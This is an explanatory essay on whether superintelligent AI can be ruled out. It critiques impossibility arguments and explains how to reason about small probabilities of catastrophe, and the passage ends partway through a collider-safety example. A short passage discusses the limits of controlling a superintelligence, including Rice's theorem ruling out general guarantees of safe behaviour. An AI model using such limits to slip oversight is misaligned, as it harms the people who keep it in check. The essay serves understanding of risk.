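# Whether superintelligent AI can be ruled out, and how to reason about unlikely but catastrophic technical possibilities

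## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good expected this to lead "unquestionably" to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

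An AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work, including research, is now usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He left open whether it would be conscious. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. It also excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else.

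There is less agreement on how big the margin must be. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group, sets a measurable standard. The gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave a more extreme example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), describing a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all 8 billion people. Two people can disagree about superintelligence just because they have different margins in mind. Good's inference depends on the AI's research ability, since the explosion is supposed to come from machines that are better than people at designing machines.

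Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because one better machine is not enough for an explosion. As the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the design step has to repeat, so that one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Ord calls this loop recursive self-improvement. He uses the term broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can be under way without an intelligence explosion. Good's premises imply that a better machine can be built, but not how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. If each generation added half as much capability as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain, however long the loop ran.

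Good had been more tentative three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but conceded that it might have one, which would leave the world with machines that translate, search and write uninspired poetry. By 1965 his forecast was looser, and he said only that success was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Alan Turing had predicted something similar in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble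 powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser, 2012).

Both of the dates Good gave for an ultraintelligent machine passed without one. This is a reason to doubt his sense of timing and to distrust confident dates from anyone, but it is hardly any evidence about whether such a machine can exist.

As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about whether one is years or decades away. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. AI also already does part of the work of building new AI. Ord gives the examples of writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them.

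### Four separate questions

People who argue about superintelligence tend to slide between four questions:

- Can such a system exist at all?
- Could a research lab build it?
- Could it arrive suddenly?
- Does the possibility deserve attention now?

The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, similarly asks whether a superintelligent machine is possible, then whether humans will build one, whether the takeoff will be hard or soft, and who would end up in charge. He calls these questions nested. If no such machine can exist, the later questions do not arise, but answering yes to one question does not settle the next.

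Whether to pay attention to superintelligent AI now is a practical question rather than a factual one. The answer depends on how likely such AI is, how much is at stake and whether early work would help. Someone who is unsure about all the factual questions can still sensibly decide that the possibility deserves attention now.

Both sceptics and enthusiasts can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. A sceptic might show that an overnight jump is implausible and conclude that there is nothing to worry about, but an AI that took twenty years to surpass human ability would still surpass it. An enthusiast might show that no law of physics rules out superintelligent AI and conclude that it will arrive by 2030.

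Separating the questions also helps us avoid being misled by a persuasive story. A story can be improbable even when each of its steps is probable. If four steps each have an 80% chance, given the steps before, the chance that all four happen is only 41%. For this reason, Muehlhauser (2012) declined to tell detailed stories about the future when defending the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### What "possible" means

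"Cannot" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten claims that something is impossible, which are true for different reasons. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no plane is fast enough yet.

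The Atlantic crossing is enough to show four senses of "possible".

Something is **logically possible**, in the standard definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Traveling at ten times the speed of light is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction, even though physics rules it out. A married bachelor is logically impossible because a bachelor is by definition unmarried.

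**Physically possible.** Crossing in under an hour breaks no law of nature. A spacecraft in low orbit covers the distance in about twelve minutes.

Something is **technically achievable** if people know how to do it, or can learn how with the money, time and materials they can realistically get. Crossing the Atlantic in three and a half hours is an example, since Concorde carried paying passengers that fast until 2003.

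Something can be achievable without being **likely**. A passenger who boards an ordinary flight from London to New York this morning will probably arrive by tonight. A supersonic crossing is also achievable, but the passenger will almost certainly not make one, because no airline offers it.

Each sense is stricter than the one before, so the earlier ones are easier to establish. Showing that superintelligence involves no contradiction establishes almost nothing, and showing that it breaks no law of nature still leaves open whether any lab could find the design or pay for the computers. A refutation in an earlier sense also rules out the later ones, so a sound proof that the laws of physics exclude superintelligence would settle the engineering question as well.

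"It cannot be ruled out" is a different kind of claim, because it depends on what evidence someone has. When a detective says that Fred cannot be the killer, she means that her evidence rules him out. Philosophers call this sense of possibility epistemic, and it varies from person to person because people have different evidence. Something can be impossible in another sense even though nobody can yet rule it out. Gold has atomic number 79, and on the view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substance with atomic number 78 would not be gold. Yet before chemists had worked out gold's atomic number, nobody could have ruled out 78.

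So saying that superintelligence cannot be ruled out means only that its probability, on the speaker's evidence, is above zero. A coin landing heads on the next toss cannot be ruled out, and neither can forty heads in a row, which has a chance of about one in a trillion.

### Credence, expected value and the stakes

Saying anything more useful requires a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. If their judgement is good, roughly one in ten of the claims they give a credence of 0.1 will turn out to be true.

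Good was careful about assigning a probability of zero. He was a Bayesian, so he treated probabilities as beliefs to revise as evidence comes in. According to a book excerpt by James Barrat at Gizmodo, Good disbelieved in God but kept a small positive probability on God's existence, so that evidence could in principle change his mind. To revise the odds on a claim, a Bayesian multiplies them by a factor that measures how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Zero multiplied by any such factor is still zero, so no evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero. Most people who call superintelligence impossible probably don't mean to rule out changing their minds. But they concede very little by granting that the probability is above zero.

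How to act on a probability depends on the stakes, and expected value is the standard way to combine the two. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house is worth $400,000, the chance that fire destroys it this year is 1 in 1,000, and full insurance costs $500. The expected loss from fire is 0.001 × $400,000, or $400. The policy costs $100 more than that, so on average the owner loses money by buying it. But losing the house would ruin the owner, who considers it as bad as losing $1,000,000. Counted that way, the expected loss is $1,000, and the policy is worth buying.

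The owner is 99.9% sure that there will be no fire, and buys insurance anyway. A year without a fire wouldn't make the purchase a mistake. If the chance of a fire were instead 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be only $10, and paying $500 to avoid it would be silly. No one can rule out a fire in either case. The decision depends on how far above zero the probability is (the break-even point is 1 in 2,000) and on how bad the owner thinks the loss would be.

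Both numbers are much harder to estimate for superintelligence, because there is no record of superintelligences comparable to insurers' records of many thousands of fires. The worst outcomes would also leave nobody to compensate, so the money has to be spent on prevention.

Those outcomes are called existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This follows the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013). *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why the definition shouldn't simply be extinction. Humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. Some outcomes that people survive also need to be included. A nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might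 use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves counts such cases because they could destroy nearly as much of the future's value as extinction would. How much value that is remains disputed, partly because philosophers disagree about whether it matters that future people never get to live.

A lab could build a superintelligent AI without causing an existential catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe has to be estimated separately from the chance that such an AI is built.

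### What counts as sudden

"Sudden" also needs a number. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he later classified the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, or "takeoff", by how long it lasts. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

His middle category is too wide, since three months and nine years are very different amounts of warning. A better cut-off would depend on what people could do in the meantime. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force. It is therefore reasonable to call a passage sudden if it takes anywhere from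 days to about three years, and to specify each time which part of that range is meant, because claiming that it would take a weekend is much stronger than claiming thirty months and needs much better evidence.

The length of a takeoff also depends on where it is measured from. The AI Futures Project counts from the point at which AI can replace a leading project's entire coding staff, which may come well before AI matches people at everything else. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence less than a year after that point and a 60% chance of reaching it in less than three. Someone who expected the same future but counted from a later point could report a shorter takeoff. A sudden takeoff also need not be soon, since a six-month transition could begin in 2060.

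### The order of the steps

The arguments that superintelligence is impossible come first, because one sound argument would end the inquiry. Even an argument that looks sound may contain a mistake, so the next step is to ask how much doubt it leaves. Particle accelerator safety is a clearer example of this problem than AI, since physicists have had to argue in detail that their machines could not destroy the Earth. If the impossibility arguments fall short, the next questions are whether a lab could actually build a superintelligent system and whether the last stretch of progress could be sudden. The answer to the second question depends on the mathematics of self-improvement and on evidence about what slows research down. It is worth settling on a credence and weighing it against the stakes only after examining these questions. A tiny credence needs special care, because expected value calculations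 can give strange results when they combine a minute probability with an enormous loss. The last step is to state the result in public without making it sound more certain or more absurd than it is.

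## Testing arguments that such an AI cannot be built

Most people cannot check a proof in complexity theory line by line, and a book-length argument about the nature of living systems is not much easier. But a reader can often tell that an impossibility argument does not apply to superintelligence without finding the faulty step. It helps to ask:

- Does the argument also "prove" that something already achieved is impossible?
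- Does it describe the real problem, or only the worst case?
- Does it bar superior performance, or only human likeness?

An argument that such an AI cannot be built contains a mistake if it would also rule out something that already exists, even if nobody can find the mistake. In 1890, for example, an argument that no heavier-than-air machine could fly was mistaken if it applied equally well to birds. Arguments about AI can be tested in the same way against human brains, which a physical process produced, and against existing AI systems.

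Worst cases need a separate question because computer scientists usually rate a problem's difficulty by its hardest instances, while a lab only has to solve the instances it meets. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest round trip for every possible set of cities, and most experts believe there isn't one. Even so, in 2006 William Cook and his collaborators found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the point that complexity theory is mostly about fully general solutions and how the computing resources they need grow as problems become arbitrarily large.

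An argument that AI can't think like a person doesn't rule out superintelligence, which only has to do intellectual work better than people do, not in the same way or with the same mistakes. Similarly, no airplane flies like a swallow, and a proof that none ever could might have been correct without ruling out air travel.

An argument that fails one of these tests can still have a true conclusion, but it gives no good reason to believe that conclusion. Some doubt would remain even if an argument passed all three, because it could still contain an error that nobody has noticed.

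### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues try to prove mathematically that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they claim that finding it would take astronomical resources. If they are right, human-like AI is physically possible but not technically achievable.

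They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia's data on human behaviour are free and contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, AI-by-Learning, goes as follows. A situation s is a string of n bits, so n measures how complicated situations can get. A behaviour is also a string of bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s contains those that a human might show in situation s. Ingenia draws examples of situations paired with human behaviours, and must then find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

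Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a human might do. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would do so, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human, and the margin is 1/n. At n = 100, a program that picks the human one 51% of the time is good enough. Ingenia also needs only a small chance of finding such a program, as long as that chance shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n.

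Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this modest task is intractable, meaning that the number of steps any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. For example, when n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

Their proof is a reduction. They show that anyone who could do Ingenia's task quickly could also quickly solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. That problem also starts from examples: strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. The solver has a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. The reduction runs like this:

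1. Suppose that somebody has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning.
2. Feed M the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour. M produces a program.
3. Try the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

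This procedure would almost always give the right answer. If a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a small chance of producing a program that beats a coin toss, so with enough runs, at least one success is nearly certain. (If the chance is 1% per run, the chance that 700 runs all fail is less than one in a thousand.) If no short program beats a coin toss, M cannot find one. Every step is fast, so M would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result rules that out, so M cannot exist. This argument depends on an unproved assumption, related to P ≠ NP, that most experts accept: some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, even with randomness.

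Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also argue that engineers could not build language, reasoning and perception separately and join them up, because if both the parts and the joining were easy, the whole would be easy too.

The argument looks so strong because the bar is so low. If no method can reach even 51% with perfect data, then better chips and cleverer algorithms won't help.

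### What the proof leaves out

The problem is in step 2. The labels in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle can follow any pattern, including the hardest to learn, and they are not human behaviour. M has to work on them only because the formal definition of AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for every distribution of situations and behaviours. Ingenia needs only a method that works for the distribution that people produce. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and write that it has no special connection to human cognition.

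Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made this objection in a reply in the journal that had published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) writes that van Rooij and colleagues proved that unlearnable patterns exist, given the usual assumptions, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Human behaviour is full of structure. For example, people answer similar questions in similar ways, and someone who reaches for an umbrella usually thinks it is raining.

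If the proof did apply to human behaviour, it would also apply to image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs on which researchers train programs to name the main object, out of 1,000 categories. The proof works the same way if the photographs are the situations and the labels are the behaviours. A random guess is right one time in 1,000, so a program would only need to do slightly better than that to meet the proof's standard. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had the right label among its top five guesses about 85% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues' reading of the theorem therefore rules out something that engineers had done twelve years before their paper, which cites this network as an example of how large AI models can be.

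They allow that an intractable problem may be solvable when n is small. But a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.5 million bits. If the computation needed for learning really doubled with every extra bit, nobody would have made any progress in training systems on photographs.

Van Rooij and Guest returned to the theorem in June 2026, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, but did not address Guerzhoy's objection. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" (artificial general intelligence, their term for human-level AI). They come closest to an answer in a footnote in the preprint, where they accept that AI may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks but not across all domains. This does not deal with ImageNet, because the proof does not depend on the breadth of human thought. Its formal definition has no clause that separates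 a broad range of situations from a narrow one. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press statement about the article, van Rooij repeated that AI companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

Someone might still repair the proof. They would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to capture the structure in human behaviour, and show that this structure doesn't make learning easy. They would also have to account for the fact that every real learning system learns some patterns more easily than others. Restricting the proof to a subset of human behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone then has to define the subset.

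Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can reach human level. He thinks that if anybody ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anybody proves that one is possible. He also finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments depend on learnability, meaning whether training can produce a network with the required ability. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough neural network could in principle contain one, so on Guerzhoy's reading the question is whether training on text would produce such a network, which has to be tested by experiment in the absence of a proof.

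Guerzhoy also points out that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP, in which case the intractability disappears, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. We cannot strictly exclude the second option, because anyone asking the question would be living on such a planet, however rare such planets were. But assuming such an unlikely event is a lot to accept for an argument against AI. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, which no lab has. This is a fair point about resources, but billions of years would not make a truly exponential search feasible.

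Even if somebody repaired the theorem, it would still be about matching human behaviour. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. By Ingenia's standard, a move that no human would play counts as an error even if it wins the game. Van Rooij and Guest may well be right that psychologists learn little about the mind from such systems, but a decoy that did better research than any scientist would still be a superintelligence.

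### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A much older argument comes from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G, which means G is true.

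The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the mind is not a computer. The argument still has supporters, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) includes it in a case against artificial general intelligence. The best version starts by supposing that some program captures everything a certain mathematician could ever prove. That program is equivalent to a formal system F. The mathematician trusts her own reasoning, so she must accept that F is consistent, and she can therefore see that its Gödel sentence, G, is true. But F cannot prove G, so she can do something the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to any bigger program. Penrose concluded that human thought may be a process that no ordinary computer can carry out.

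The argument is weakest where it assumes that the mathematician can trust her own reasoning. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is now a complete description of everything she would ever accept as a proof, including her mistakes, and she has no way to inspect it. Feeling sure that F is consistent isn't enough, because people can feel sure of inconsistent systems. The logician Gottlob Frege felt sure of the system on which he meant to found arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in the system.

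So mathematicians might be computers that cannot verify their own consistency. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions that no human mind can settle.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would do little to rule out superintelligence, because it has little bearing on whether machines could outdo people at research. F cannot prove the sentence G, but a second machine that has the consistency of F as an extra axiom can prove it at once. A machine can also do a great deal of new mathematics without proving its own consistency, and the argument does not rule out such results. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) recalls that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They were wrong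 by decades. But in June 2026 the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* called an AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture impressive. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The praise comes from a blogger who does not expect people or machines to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime.

### The brain as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith begin their argument with biology. They argue that human intelligence is something the brain and nervous system do in constant exchange with a body and its surroundings, which makes it the work of a complex system in the technical sense. The parts of such a system change one another, and the ways they interact also change. Energy constantly flows through the system, so it never settles, and its behavior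 depends on its context and history.

Known mathematics works best where the laws and variables, or at least the statistics, stay fixed. Astronomers can therefore predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can write down the equations of a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith argue that collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because a system that keeps changing never draws twice from the same distribution, so a machine trained on its past behaviour has learned about a system that no longer exists. Since computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence. This argument is better than the usual objection that the brain is very complicated, because it explains why brute force should fail.

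Landgrebe and Smith's argument also depends on the premise that building an intelligence requires an adequate model of the system that produces intelligence in people. The Wright brothers built a working airplane without an adequate model of a bird. The argument is a serious objection to copying a brain into software, but a much weaker one to building machines that reach the same goals by other means.

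Landgrebe and Smith's record with existing systems is also poor. Their paper *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine learning could not be extended to cope with it. Chatbots now converse about almost anything. Their defenders can stress the words "full generality", since chatbots still fail in ways that no person would. But people misunderstand each other every day, so they don't master dialogue in full generality either.

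A prediction can also be useful without being exact. The atmosphere is a complex system too, and nobody can forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year. Yet in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather, beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its makers tested.

### No free lunch

According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. The theorems appear to directly refute the possibility of general intelligence.

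Suppose a lamp has three switches, which can be set in eight ways. Someone has tried seven of these settings, and each time the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was up. There are 256 ways to assign "on" or "off" to the eight settings, and only two fit these results, one in which the eighth setting follows the pattern and one in which it doesn't. If all 256 were equally likely to begin with, these two are equally likely now, and predicting that the pattern will hold is no better than predicting that it won't. So if intelligence means being good at learning in general, nothing can have more of it than anything else, and every gain on one kind of problem comes with an equal loss on another.

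The theorem is correct, but it depends on treating all 256 assignments as equally likely. Under that assumption, experience doesn't help a learner predict new cases, because almost every possible problem is noise. Anyone who uses the theorem against superintelligence therefore has to accept that people are no better at learning than goldfish. Real lamps have wiring, so someone who has tried seven settings can predict the eighth with some confidence. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that free lunches do exist once the problems have more structure. The theorem does show that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, and that one with the wrong assumptions will do badly.

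### Intelligence without a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea of "smarter than humans" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and Kelly thinks it is meaningless to call one combination of them smarter than another.

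Kelly also argues from engineering that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of AI, with various systems exceeding people in many dimensions but no single system doing better at everything people do.

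Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but a comparison doesn't always need one. A new laptop is better than one from 1995 because it is faster, holds more and weighs less, even though laptop quality has no single scale either. Most definitions of superintelligence also compare on several measures, setting the AI against the best humans field by field. Kelly's squirrel example supports his view poorly, because people decide whether to cut down the wood even though squirrels are better at finding acorns in it.

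The argument that a mind must trade one ability off against another is better, but such trade-offs only limit designs with the same resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, so an AI could be far from optimal at every task and still outperform people at all of them. It could also contain specialised subsystems or use separate tools, such as a calculator. Kelly himself describes minds as societies of different kinds of thinking.

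Kelly also argues that only human-like wet tissue could run very human-like thought in real time. That may be so, but a superintelligent AI need not think like a human, and Kelly himself regards the alienness of AI as its chief asset. He then asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence. This is logically possible, but his only evidence is that other physical quantities are finite, and a finite limit could be far above human intelligence. Kelly concedes that the assumptions he attacks might turn out to be true, so his essay is more a complaint about missing evidence than an argument that superintelligence is impossible. He and the philosopher David Thorstad also raise doubts about how fast AI could improve, but these concern speed rather than possibility.

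### Limits that bind any mind

None of these arguments shows that a superintelligence is impossible, though several rest on real theorems that would apply to a superintelligence too.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If some program H could do this, a programmer could write a program P that runs H on P's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about P, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every interesting question about what programs do. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's informal version of Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. They also cite work that extends Wolpert's results on prediction and concludes that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely.

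Some mathematicians have welcomed such limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* quotes a remark G. H. Hardy made before Turing's proof. Hardy thought it fortunate that no mechanical rules could solve every mathematical problem, because otherwise "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". He was right that no such rules exist, but this doesn't prevent machines from replacing mathematicians. A machine can be a better mathematician than Hardy without being able to solve every problem.

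Some of the practical limits are severe. If the computation needed to solve a problem doubles with every extra bit of input, a million times more computing power can handle only about 20 more bits. If the error in a forecast of a chaotic system doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A superintelligence could not calculate the future of a society in detail or play provably perfect chess. But it would not need to do either to outperform people. No human champion can beat today's chess programs, though their play is nowhere near provably perfect.

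The same limits apply to the people who would have to keep a superintelligence under control. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether any given AI program will behave safely. But this is also a worst-case result. Engineers can still prove that a particular program, written with the proof in mind, will never do certain things.

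## How much doubt remains when an argument says something cannot happen

Even if someone published a proof that nobody can ever build a superintelligence, and no reader could find an error in it, it would be a mistake to put the probability at zero, because careful readers sometimes miss errors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much difference this makes when an argument concludes that something is extremely unlikely or impossible.

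Let X be the event in question, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really calculated P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The reader wants to know P(X), which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, the report's argument looks solid, and the reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. The reader thinks catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and gives it a one in a thousand chance in that case. The part of the formula after the plus sign is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The part before it adds only about one in a billion. The reader should therefore put the chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand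 times the reported figure.

Almost all of that one-in-a-million probability comes from the possibility of a mistake, so it would hardly change if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion. Even if the report had said the catastrophe was impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the answer would still be one in a million.

A flaw in an argument for an extreme probability usually moves the estimate back towards the middle, rather than equally in either direction, because the argument was the only reason for the extreme figure. The LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model turns out to have a bug, people should go back to what they would have believed without it, which might be 50%, instead of concluding that the true chance is probably near the model's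 figure.

If a reader is 99% sure that an argument is sound, and would go back to their earlier opinion if it weren't, the argument can therefore reduce their credence by a factor of at most about 100. The post contrasts this with a creationist who calculated that a living cell had one chance in 10^4,478,296 of assembling by accident, and took this as the odds in favour of God. Biologists don't think that cells arose from molecules coming together at random, so the number has no bearing on the question, even though the arithmetic may well be right for that process.

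### Three places for a mistake

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, models the positions and speeds of the relevant bodies, and does the calculations. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are good enough for the purpose and the calculations are correct. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier parts are right, the whole argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

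Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as their example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. They attribute the error to radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and was then unknown. This explanation may be wrong. In 1895, a year before radioactivity was discovered, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry showed that the estimate could rise to billions of years if heat moved more easily through the Earth's interior than through its crust. So Kelvin's model was also wrong, and a critic could have noticed this at the time.

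The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, were experts in a hard science who knew that a mistake could kill people. Their theory was adequate, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which added a great deal to the explosion. They predicted a yield of four to eight megatons for the test on 1 March 1954, and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

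Calculations can also go wrong through simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on slips in risk assessments, so they looked at hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. They think risk analysts are probably more careful, and that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical articles if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones.

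None of these rates applies directly to a proof or a physics paper. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers could be higher. But many errors don't undermine a paper's conclusion, and only those that do count towards P(not A). Ord and colleagues also cite a check of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. For a technical argument that experts have checked well, one in a thousand is a defensible guess for P(not A), but one in a billion is too low.

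### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was built to smash gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people worried that it would create a black hole, or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. The most serious discussion was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract atomic nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

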